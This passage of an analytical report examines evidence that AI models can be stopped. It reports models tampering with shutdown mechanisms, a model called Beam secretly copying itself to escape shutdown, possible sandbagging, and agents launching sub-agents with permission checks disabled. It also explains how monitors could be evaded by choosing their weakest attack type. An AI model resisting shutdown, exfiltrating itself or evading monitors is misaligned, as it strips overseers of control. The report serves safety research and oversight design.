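Retries probably help less than this arithmetic suggests, because attempts by the same model at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A model that misunderstands a task once may misunderstand it every time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) account for this correlation in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

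METR tested agents working alone. Its closest approximation to a group was a "composite" agent that matched the best-performing model on each task. The composite had a horizon of about 10 hours, or more than 15 with the broken tasks removed, but METR warned that this method picks the luckiest agent after the results are in. A real group could approach that performance only if it had several tries and could recognise which had worked. That is fairly easy when installing a copy, but a group trying to stay hidden may not find out that it has failed until someone shuts it down. More agents also mean more chances of being noticed.

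METR allowed a single agent up to 32 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt, but saw only a modest benefit beyond five million. This makes it less likely that the model failed because it had too little time to think, but it doesn't test cooperation.

### What METR had to take on trust

METR's case relied partly on statements from OpenAI that METR did not verify. OpenAI told METR that it had not suppressed relevant abilities in the model, had not trained it to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR said this did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

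The assurances mattered because METR expected the model to recognise its tests easily, which would let it underperform on purpose. METR looked through 81 transcripts that included the model's written reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging, but acknowledged that it might not have found direct evidence even if sandbagging had occurred. The best evidence against sandbagging was that the result fitted OpenAI's expectations, other benchmarks and the performance of earlier models, since a model hiding a large jump in ability would have had to hide it in all those places.

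METR also argued that a model this unreliable would struggle to carry out sophisticated sabotage. On its own, this argument would be circular, because a sandbagging model would also look unreliable. METR avoided some of the circularity by relying on projections from previous models, but those projections still assume that the earlier models weren't sandbagging and that the trend continued.

The pace of AI progress can change. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, including METR's time horizon, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. METR's forecast holds only if there is no exceptional breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), written after it tested GPT-5, had already warned that extending this approach to more capable models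 would take considerable work.

### The forecast and what followed

For OpenAI's own models, the forecast seems to have held at first. Aigazine reported that METR's estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex was about 6.5 hours, well below the limit. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was closer to the limit. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave it as about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too conservative.

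The upper end of that range matters most for an inability argument. Less than four months after assessing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could no longer use its test to rule out a horizon above 20 hours for a leading model. None of the tasks in the suite took more than 30 hours, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the expanded version as nearly saturated. Anthropic's tests of autonomy had the same problem.

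METR introduced longer and more open-ended tasks that autumn. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cited the technology news site The Information in reporting that leading models could now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow roughly tenfold in twelve months (3.3 doublings), which would turn 2 hours 42 minutes into 27 hours.

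That is short of a 40-hour week, but the old and new figures come from different tasks. When METR changed its suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. If the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had risen by as much, it would have been about 4 hours 10 minutes, and ten times that is about 42 hours. Either way, METR could not reuse its argument from the year before. A horizon of about a work week is above the highest level at which METR had said that a model couldn't replicate and survive, though it doesn't show that a model can.

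### How long an inability claim lasts

A claim about one fixed model doesn't expire because newer models are better. It weakens only if people find better ways of running that model. A claim that covers whatever a developer will build next has a much shorter life, which depends on the gap between the measured horizon and the required one:

months covered = doubling time in months × log₂(required horizon / measured horizon)

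The 20-hour requirement is 2.9 doublings above the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. At the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, the claim of inability would hold for about 20 months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would hold for about ten, or just over six if the true horizon were at the top of METR's error range. If the developer had already been using the model internally for two months, about four of those six months would remain.

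Researchers know the growth rate of time horizons better than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the times recorded for humans to complete the tasks, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At the recent growth rate, a change of that size is equivalent to more than four months of progress.

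A developer can roughly estimate the margin it needs from the same numbers. To cover six months at the recent pace, the required horizon must be 3.2 times the measured one. Allowing for two months of internal use multiplies that by about 1.5, and using the top of METR's error range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max multiplies it by another 2.2, for a total margin of about ten times. METR's forecast needed a margin of only five times because it assumed slower growth and did not combine the worst case for every factor.

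A tenfold margin above a horizon of about one work week would be about ten work weeks. To make the same argument about the models of late 2026, METR would need good reason to think that rogue replication is at least that hard, and it would need tasks long enough to show that the models can't do work of that length.

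## Experiments on whether models interfere with their own shutdown

METR's case about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rested on what the model could do. A developer might instead argue that its model would not get past the first of the four steps, because it would never try to prevent its own shutdown. The evidence for this comes from propensity evaluations in which a model learns that it is about to be shut down and has some way to interfere.

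### A shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research ran the best-known of these tests, published in July 2025 as *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. Palisade gave each model a set of simple maths problems to solve. Partway through, the model received a notice that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the set unfinished, or tamper with the shutdown mechanism and carry on.

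OpenAI's o3 tampered with the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. Its instructions had not forbidden this, so Palisade added the sentence "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI reasoning models still interfered in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when given the instruction, and Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never interfered, even without it.

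Critics objected that the models had conflicting orders, since they couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Palisade tried four clearer wordings, and interference fell but did not disappear. OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it even if the task was unfinished. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small outside replication using Palisade's code, found that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs despite a similar instruction.

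Palisade later extended the experiment to 13 models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction in the user's message to comply with shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the message said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

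However, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported that stricter instructions raised Grok 4's interference rate from 93% to 97%. The difference is probably due to where the instruction appeared. Palisade had found that models interfered more when it moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to do the opposite. A developer that relies on a standing instruction to accept shutdown should therefore test it exactly where it will appear in use.

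### Survival drive or unclear instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* that unclear instructions explained the behaviour. They built a close copy of Palisade's test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of several versions. They defined compliance more strictly than Palisade did. The model had to request the next problem immediately, so a run in which it first tried to save its answers counted as a failure, even if it didn't tamper with anything.

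| Version of the test | Immediate compliance by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown if a notice appears | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before the task, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

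OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three versions. When Gemini failed to comply despite the basic instruction, its written reasoning included statements that it needed to complete the task or at least save its progress. In 89% of those failures, the reasoning also included speculation that the shutdown notice might be part of the challenge.

Palisade's clarified wordings worked less well than DeepMind's, even in DeepMind's version of the test. One reason may be that DeepMind told the model to comply by continuing to ask for problems. Before the team added this instruction, Gemini sometimes did nothing, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown.

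According to Live Science, Palisade replied that survival behaviour and ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation". It thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, which rewards models for completing tasks and may train some of them to put completion ahead of following instructions carefully.

In both accounts, the model interferes in order to finish the maths. They differ over whether it misread its instructions or had learned to override them. An experiment by a commenter on Palisade's post fits the second account. The commenter rewrote the task so that, after a shutdown notice, the model could score points only by letting the shutdown happen. Warning the model that it would never run again then made no appreciable difference, whereas a similar warning in Palisade's original setup had substantially increased resistance in every model tested.

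The evidence against a survival drive in these models is fairly good, although Gemini often suspected that the threat wasn't real. Rajamanoharan and Nanda see the behaviour as a sign of accident risk, not of a model pursuing its own agenda. These findings are only partly reassuring about whether people could stop a model, because people usually need to stop an agent in the middle of a task, when shutdown conflicts with finishing it. Gemini always allowed shutdown when it came after the task, but that result does not cover this case. Clear instructions help only if the deployer thinks to write them.

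A reader of the DeepMind post made the more basic objection that being shut down gets in the way of almost any task, so a model that interferes to finish its work is already following the reasoning that worries safety researchers, even if it has no general wish to survive. One author replied that the problem becomes much easier to solve if a plain-English rule reliably overrides that reasoning. The disagreement depends on whether such rules will keep working as models improve, which a few thousand runs on models from 2025 can't settle.

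### Requests that a model can verify

Models can also be unsure who is asking them to stop. Outsiders could easily disable an agent that stops whenever any text tells it to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in 63,000 trials by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents doing software work. The models had a way to check that a request came from their operator.

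With this check available, the models failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of trials, depending on the set of tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on every set, while Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on one. On that set, removing the check raised Fable 5's rate from 0% to 23% and Qwen's from 11.7% to 47.5%. Doubt about the request may therefore explain much of what looks like resistance, but it doesn't explain all of it. In recordings of real developers' sessions, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

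In most of the failures on the two benchmark sets, the model kept working on the task. This is much milder than what Palisade observed, because an operator can still end the program.

Different models also do badly on different tests. Grok 4 resisted shutdown the most in Palisade's experiments, but a later version, Grok 4.6, resisted at most 0.4% of the time when it could verify the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at or below 1.1% on the same test, but Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) found in *Instrumental Choices* that it took shortcuts around official procedures in 16.7% of runs, one of the two highest rates among ten models. Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions about shutdown resistance from a single task, and the same caution applies when a model passes.

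### The Beam audit

In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection published an audit of this kind for Beam, its first open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 scenarios, each of which gave the model a task and a separate opportunity to weaken some control over itself. In the three scenarios on shutdown resistance, Beam received a request to uninstall itself, learned mid-task that it would be retired, or came across a scheduled shutdown that it could disable.

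Reflection ran each scenario 20 times. A second AI model simulated every tool and service that Beam used, then graded the transcript from 1 to 10 for how fully Beam had broken the rules. A grade of 7 or more meant that Beam had attempted or carried out a clear violation. Reflection discarded some runs, such as those that never reached the decision point and those in which Beam seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

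Beam never reached the threshold for shutdown resistance in the three scenarios that tested for it. Even if all 60 runs count, the true rate in those scenarios could still be almost 5%.

The audit's findings on what Reflection calls unauthorized persistence make this result less comforting. In one scenario, Beam learned that it would be permanently shut down before it could finish its job. It began copying itself to an external workspace so that the copy could finish the work, and it never disclosed this. Beam typically acknowledged beforehand that the rules forbade the export. Its violation rate across the category's three scenarios was 0.3, and all the violations came from this one. If Reflection discarded similar numbers of runs from each scenario, Beam must have tried to copy itself in roughly nine out of ten runs of this one.

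The zero for "shutdown resistance" is therefore misleading by itself. Beam left the off switch alone but tried to put a copy of itself where the switch would not reach it. Reflection rated the loss-of-control risk as limited, partly because it considered the violation rates low and found that Beam was trying to complete its task, not to preserve itself. The motive matters for predicting when the model would do this again, but people would have to find the copy regardless of the motive.

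### Three explanations for a clean result

Several of the models that Reflection compared with Beam scored zero on the self-copying scenario. In the transcripts Reflection reviewed, these models had not noticed that the shutdown would cut their work short, so they never considered copying themselves. Beam may have scored worse partly because it understood its situation better. A more capable successor to one of the other models might also notice that shutdown would interrupt its work, and start copying itself even though it was no less willing to accept shutdown than its predecessor.

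When a model never interferes in a test, there are at least three possible explanations:

- It is willing to be stopped.
- It did not see that being stopped conflicted with its task.
- It saw the conflict but expected an attempt to fail, or expected someone to catch it.

Compliance in testing gives a developer much reason to expect the same behaviour after release only if the model complied because it was willing to be shut down, since a released model may be more observant or have better opportunities to interfere. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) uses a simple game to describe a model that is waiting for a better opportunity. The AI can comply, defect or pretend, where pretending means serving its own goals as far as it can with no risk of detection. Complying and pretending look the same to the evaluator, and a misaligned AI in this game never chooses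 to comply.

Transcripts can sometimes show that the model noticed the conflict. In one task in *Instrumental Choices*, a model had to prevent a budget shortfall from slowing a company's services, but the approved ways of doing so were not enough. GPT-5.5 left the task incomplete, although it could have taken another team's credits. It also reported the remaining shortfall, so it had clearly seen the problem. When a model just works until the shutdown arrives, the transcript is much less informative about whether it noticed the conflict.

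A better test would change the scenario and see whether the model's behaviour changes with it. The three explanations predict different results:

| Change to the scenario | Model is willing to be stopped | Model missed the conflict | Model expected to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| State plainly that shutdown will come before the task is finished | No interference | Interference may appear | No interference |
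| Make interference easy and apparently unobserved | No interference | No interference | Interference may appear |
| Make both changes | No interference | Interference may appear | Interference may appear |

Testers need to try both changes together because either one alone would reveal nothing if the model had missed the conflict and would act only when it expected to succeed.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal in *Propensity Inference*. They point out that a model that rarely interferes with its shutdown might care little about its survival, or might merely avoid meddling with processes people have set up. Comparing cases where interference could and couldn't change the outcome would help to tell these apart. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, varied this and 11 other features of its scenarios across 23 models. The four features with the largest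 effects included conflicts between the model's goals and people's goals, but not whether an action would achieve its aim. This is evidence against the idea that those models were waiting for a better chance, but it is weak because most of the scenarios involved things like suppressing a message rather than disabling an off switch.

In experiments by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, small changes to the setup greatly affected how often models took a shortcut. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and about 0.5% if it didn't. When the rules forbade it, they took it in 2% of runs, but in 18% once the team had blocked the approved way of finishing. A model that behaves well when it has an approved way to complete its task may therefore not do so when it has none. Beam's self-copying fits this pattern, since the shutdown would have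 left it no time to finish.

Changing the scenario has drawbacks too. Stating the conflict very explicitly can hint that the model should do something about it, and an opportunity to interfere that seems too easy may look like a trap. A model that treated every such opportunity as a trap would pass all of these tests. Developers would also need more runs than Reflection used. If a change raised the true rate of interference from zero to 5%, 20 runs would still have a 36% chance of showing none.

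### Whether an attempt would succeed

Even an exact measure of how often a model tries to avoid shutdown is weak evidence of how often it would succeed. Reflection acknowledges that its audits don't show whether Beam could get past working safeguards, or whether it would try to in deployment. Beam's external workspace existed only in the text that the auditing model wrote, so Beam did not have to get a huge file across a real network or past anyone whose job was to stop it.

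Palisade's setup also made interference easy because the shutdown mechanism was on the computer that the model was using, and the shutdown began only when the model asked for another problem. A developer that ends the program from another machine doesn't need the model's cooperation. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a model's output has no effect until the surrounding program executes it, so whether people can halt the system also depends on what that program may do and who controls its permissions. A model that nearly always interferes but has no access to the stop mechanism could be easier to stop than one that interferes once in 1,000 runs but has wide permissions and many copies at work.

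In a trial with the testing company Andon Labs, Beam runs a vending business in Reflection's New York office. Reflection is recording what Beam attempts as well as the outcomes. Some attempts may fail because Andon Labs caps Beam's spending and requires a person to approve bank transfers.

Testers would also have to look for resistance that comes before any request to stop. Biyani and colleagues note that they always delivered the request and then recorded the response. A model that manipulated its operator into never sending the request would have scored as fully compliant.

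## Red-team tests of monitoring as evidence that a model can be stopped

A model that never touches the off switch in a propensity evaluation may be willing to stop, or it may be waiting for a better chance. More testing of the same kind can't settle which. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that no finite assessment can rule out an adversary that behaves normally until someone clears it for use. If nobody inspects the next H uses, such an adversary can cause, on average, at least this many extra harmful events:

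H × (v − p) × c

Here v is the rate of harmful events once the adversary becomes active, p is the ordinary rate, and c is the chance that a harmless system passes the assessment. With 10,000 uses, v = 1%, p = 0 and c = 95%, this gives 95 harmful events. A stricter test doesn't reduce that number unless it also fails more harmless systems, but monitoring the system after release can.

A control evaluation assumes that the model is hostile, so it does not have to determine the model's motives. A red team plays the model and tries to do harm without alerting the monitor, a program or another AI model that reviews an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. The developer records how often the monitor catches the red team.

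The best argument for these tests is that they don't require anyone to trust the model. If the red team attacked as well as the model could, the result holds whether the model is honest, confused or waiting for a chance to attack. But when the monitor is itself an AI model, its reliability needs a separate argument, as Clymer and colleagues point out. The weights must also be secure, because anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Beam, so a control evaluation can cover one operator's setup but not everyone else's.

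### Catch rates and false alarms

A monitor that flags every action catches every attack, so a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate. If a company's agents take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff have 1,000 false alerts to read each day. At five minutes each, that takes about 83 hours, which is enough work for about ten full-time reviewers.

A company that can't review all of a monitor's false alarms will make the monitor less sensitive, and it will then miss more attacks. Testers therefore need to measure the share of attacks the monitor catches at the sensitivity the company will use. The AI Security Institute revised one of its own monitors several times to reduce false alarms. It then ran the monitor on examples that people had identified by hand to estimate how many cases it missed.

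### No successes in 100 attempts

Suppose the red team makes 100 attempts and they all fail. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^100. That falls to 5% when p is about 3%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 3%. After n failures and no successes, the bound is about 3/n, provided n is more than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when some surgeons were reporting no complications from keyhole operations.

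If 3% of the red team's attacks succeed, a model that makes comparable attacks in all of 10,000 uses would succeed about 300 times. If it attacks in only a tenth of those uses, it would succeed about 30 times.

The 300 is an upper limit, not a forecast. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that if the true rate were above such a limit, a test would have had at most a 5% chance of showing no system failures. A forecast also needs a starting belief about the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that starting beliefs meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting advice when nothing has happened yet. In this example, two common choices of starting belief predict about 98 and 50 successes in 10,000 uses.

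Any of these numbers is too high if a single success would leave a copy of the model running where nobody can stop it. The red team would have to fail about 30,000 times in a row to bring the upper bound down to one in 10,000.

Those attempts would also have to be independent, which they rarely are. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that an expert who makes 100 attempts, adjusting each to the results of the last, has run one trial. The upper bound after a single failed campaign is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. If the 100 attempts instead come in ten groups of ten, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, they are equivalent to about 53 independent attempts, and the bound rises from 3% to more than 5%.

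### Twenty attempts and twenty steps

Suppose a monitor has a 95% chance of catching each of a red team's harmful attempts, independently of the others. Over 20 attempts, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. But if a plan needs 20 unnoticed steps in a row, its chance of success is 0.05^20, or about one in 10^26.

The same monitor is therefore weak protection against harm that takes one action, such as disabling the alerts, and very strong protection against a long plan. How well it protects against self-exfiltration depends on how many separate actions it takes to get the weights out and whether the monitor would flag each one.

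The tiny probability that the long plan succeeds depends heavily on the assumption that the monitor catches or misses each attempt independently. A monitor that always misses 5% of strategies and always catches the others also has a 95% catch rate. Against this monitor, a model that picks one strategy at random and sticks to it has a 5% chance of getting at least one of 20 attempts through, and the same 5% chance of completing all 20 steps.

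A hostile model might choose the kind of attack that the monitor is worst at catching. Suppose a red team tries ten kinds of attack equally often, and the monitor catches nine of them every time and the tenth half the time. The average catch rate is 95%, but a model that works out which kind is the tenth and uses only that one would be caught half the time. Developers should report the lowest catch rate for any kind of attack as well as the average.

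What happens after a catch also matters. For the 20-step plan, with independent catches:

| Response to a caught step | What the model would need |
|---|---|
| Someone shuts the model down | A one-in-10^26 stroke of luck |
| The model loses its progress but may start again | About 10^26 attempted steps, on average |
| The safeguards block that step, and the model keeps its progress | About 400 attempted steps, on average |

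An agent could attempt 400 steps in an afternoon. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between testing and real use when they reanalysed an older capability test, in which early Gemini models had failed all ten tries at each of four stages. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, those results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing stays below 1% for up to 185 attempts at single stages. If the agent keeps its progress, they support that limit for only ten attempts. Both figures assume that attempts in real use are no more likely to succeed than those in the test, which the test cannot check.

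### Whether the red team is good enough

These calculations use the red team's success rate as a stand-in for the model's, so the red team must be at least as able as the model. Preparation alone can also change the result greatly. AISI found that one monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of harmful actions in standard tests but up to 23% when the attacks were better prepared (Faisal, 2026, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*). At a miss rate of 0.5%, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts gets past the monitor is about 10%. At 23%, it is more than 99%.

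The result of a red-team test also depends on how long the testers spend. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, though every system remained vulnerable. If the testers had stopped after an hour, they might have reported that the newer model's protections had no such flaw.

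A developer can check the red team by giving it safeguards with a known flaw. Kaur calls this a positive control and says that few laboratories report the results. Suppose a red team gets past flawed safeguards in 90% of campaigns and past sound ones in 10%. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the safeguards are flawed by a factor of nine, so a developer who started with a 50% probability of a flaw should lower it to 10%. But if the team also gets past sound safeguards 85% of the time, a failed campaign only lowers that probability from 50% to 40%. A few campaigns by a team with a good record on such checks can be stronger evidence than thousands of routine attempts.

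The most serious objection is that people can't stand in for a model more capable than they are. They may not think of its best plan, and a planted flaw tests only whether they can find the kinds of flaw that people know how to plant. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) compared more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The study tested attacks on models' own safety rules, so it applies to monitors only by analogy. But it suggests that a human red team's failure to beat a monitor will become less informative as models become more capable.

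Clymer and colleagues argue that a red team might keep up with a moderately capable model because the team knows how the safeguards work, can try again after a failure, and can use AI assistance. A model in use may have none of these advantages, and it can't devote all its computing power to planning an escape while doing its job. These differences could make up for a modest gap in ability. For models whose work people can no longer reliably check, Clymer and colleagues doubt that developers could justify treating a red team as comparable to the model.

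Developers could test how much the gap in ability between red team and model matters by sending red teams of different strengths against the same safeguards. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) took a similar approach, using four games between an overseer and the system it oversees to model how the overseer's chance of success depends on the difference in their abilities. If catch rates barely fall as the attackers improve, the safeguards would probably still work against a model slightly better than the best red team. A steep fall would mean the result is close to useless as evidence about the next model.

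The developer could also have the model itself plan the attacks. That closes the gap in ability, but the developer must again trust the model, since a hostile one could hold back its best ideas. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which would help a hostile model hold back during tests.

### Whether the result still holds in use

Even an excellent red team can only attack the setup it is given. Engineers who estimate the reliability of ordinary software have to choose each test case as often as it would come up in operation, according to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). This means, as Kaur points out, that a clean result puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in real use without some assumption linking the test to that use.

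A control evaluation could differ from deployment in the agents' permissions, the length of their tasks and the number of agents running at once. A monitor tested on hour-long coding jobs may do much worse with an agent that manages a data centre for a month. Reviewers who know that a test is under way are also likely to read alerts more carefully than they would in deployment.

The best evidence of how well a test result holds outside the test would come from repeating the test in the real deployment. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which studied groups of AI agents, recommends this because only the procedure, not the numbers, carries over to a new deployment. It also calls for a new assessment whenever the model, its instructions or the rules around it change.

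Changing the model is probably the most important of these. Many monitors rely on a model's written reasoning, and a later model might do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews, concluded in May 2026 that the conditions current oversight depends on are likely to erode. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring a model's actions alone would be enough.

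By December, AISI had evidence from its own tests of new models that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). A developer applying an old catch rate to a new model would need to show that those properties have not changed. At this pace, it would be safer to run the test again.

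### From an alert to a shutdown

A monitor can catch an action without anyone stopping the model. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring prevents harm by triggering either automated safeguards or human review. An automated safeguard may block only the action, leaving the agent running and able to try something else. The developer could have every alert stop the agent automatically, but a company with 1,000 false alarms a day would then interrupt legitimate work 1,000 times a day.

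If the decision is left to people, someone has to read the alert, recognise that it is serious, have the authority to act, and send a stop command that reaches every running copy. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of attempts, staff read 90% of those alerts in time, they decide correctly in 90% of the cases they read, and the stop command then works 95% of the time. The chance of stopping an attempt is

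0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.73

or 73%. Raising the catch rate to 100% would bring this up to only 77%, so a developer in this position would gain more by improving the human response.

How quickly a person sees an alert also matters. In one of Palisade's runs, each hop took about 50 minutes. At that rate, an alert that sat in a queue for three hours could reach a person after three new copies were running. AISI added real-time monitoring of its own evaluations in 2026, after agents in one of its tests took action against real people. Real-time alerts still need a response, and in OpenAI's July 2026 incident an alert did not lead to a stop.

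To measure the response in a control evaluation, the red team could stage a harmless imitation of an attack on the live system without warning the staff on duty, and the developer could time how long it takes to stop every copy of the model. Repeating this at night and during busy periods would show how much the result depends on who is watching.

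## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports: from test results to a stated level of risk

Before releasing a model, a developer may have scores on dangerous skills, records of the model's behavior, and results from red-team tests of its safeguards. The developer has to combine this evidence to claim in advance that people could still stop the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its attempts to do this and summarizes each with a short rating, such as "very low" risk.

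Anthropic began with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the chance that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. The report called this chance "very low, but not fully negligible", and METR reviewed the work. With each major model, Anthropic now publishes a system card that describes its tests. It also publishes risk reports covering all its models, and in February 2026 it expected to do so every three to six months. In April it added a separate report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model so much better at hacking than its predecessors that Anthropic gave it only to selected partners.

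### The argument for Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers separately whether the model would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed, since harm requires both. Evidence about the model's tendencies helps answer the first question, and evidence about monitoring and security helps answer the second.

Anthropic's argument relies only a little on the model's inability to cause harm. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview might be able to do everything its feared scenarios required, given enough computing time, no monitoring, and repeated attempts. It argued only that the model could not do these things reliably, in secret and without practice. Five months earlier, METR could still argue that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was very unlikely to manage rogue replication at all.

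The assessment therefore depends mostly on what the model tends to do. Anthropic's main evidence came from a trial period in which its own staff used the model, because real work contains no test for the model to recognise. The rest came from audits that used invented situations and from a review of the training data. Anthropic concluded with moderate confidence that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the scenarios, though it was less confident than it had been about earlier models.

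The model was therefore already in use inside the company when Anthropic gathered its best evidence. The only part of the process that came before any real use was a 24-hour review, which the model passed before Anthropic first gave it to staff on 24 February. Staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, in which the model took reckless steps to finish a task. In rare cases it seemed to hide what it had done. The review had missed this problem. Anthropic changed the training and saw great improvement, but acknowledged that it had not known how much risk the early versions posed when it first let staff use them.

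### Two ways past the off switch

Anthropic considered six scenarios, which it calls pathways. Four involve damage to its safety research, its code or the training of later models. The other two are ways a model could avoid being shut down. One is self-exfiltration, in which the model copies itself to computers outside Anthropic's control and the copy keeps running by buying or stealing computing power. The other is a persistent rogue internal deployment, in which the model sets up a copy of itself on Anthropic's machines with weaker safeguards and the copy runs unmonitored for a sustained period.

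For each of the six pathways, Anthropic listed reasons to expect no major harm and graded how much each reason contributes. No reason got a grade above moderate.

| Pathway | Reason not to expect major harm | Rests on | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-exfiltration | The model has no hidden goals that would lead it to try | Tendency | Moderate |
| Self-exfiltration | Monitoring would probably catch an attempt | Safeguards, and the model's limited ability to act in secret | Weak |
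| Self-exfiltration | A copy outside could do little major or irreversible harm | Ability | Moderate |
| Self-exfiltration | Security measures make any one attempt somewhat unlikely to succeed | Safeguards | Weak |
| Rogue deployment | The model is unlikely to set one up | Tendency | Weak |
| Rogue deployment | The model would be unlikely to use one for harm | Tendency | Moderate |
| Rogue deployment | Monitoring would probably catch it at some point | Safeguards, and the model's limited ability to stay hidden for months | Weak |
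| Rogue deployment | Staff would notice the missing computing power | Safeguards | Weak |

Anthropic thought that if Mythos Preview tried to copy itself out, it would most likely do so as an extreme workaround, for example on a long task that outside computers would make easier. Reflection's Beam did something similar when it copied itself to an external workspace to finish a job. Anthropic expected Mythos Preview not to try to hide such an attempt, which would make it easier for monitors to catch. It also thought that keeping an outside operation going undetected was near or beyond the limit of the model's abilities.

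The grade for tendency is lower for rogue deployment because Anthropic could see why a helpful model might set up a second copy of itself, which could get around a limit on permissions or on the number of requests. Later evidence supports this worry. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports very rare cases in which the model launched further agents with permission checks switched off. These and cases of working around other safeguards made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. The launches were much smaller events than a persistent rogue deployment, but the model was trying to complete its user's task, which is the motive Anthropic had described in April.

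The table is less reassuring about shutdown than the overall rating is. For both self-exfiltration and rogue deployment, one of the reasons graded moderate supports the claim that the copy would do little harm. That is a good reason to worry less, but it doesn't affect whether people could find the copy and stop it. Without it, the case against self-exfiltration has one moderate reason and two weak ones, and the case against rogue deployment has three weak ones.

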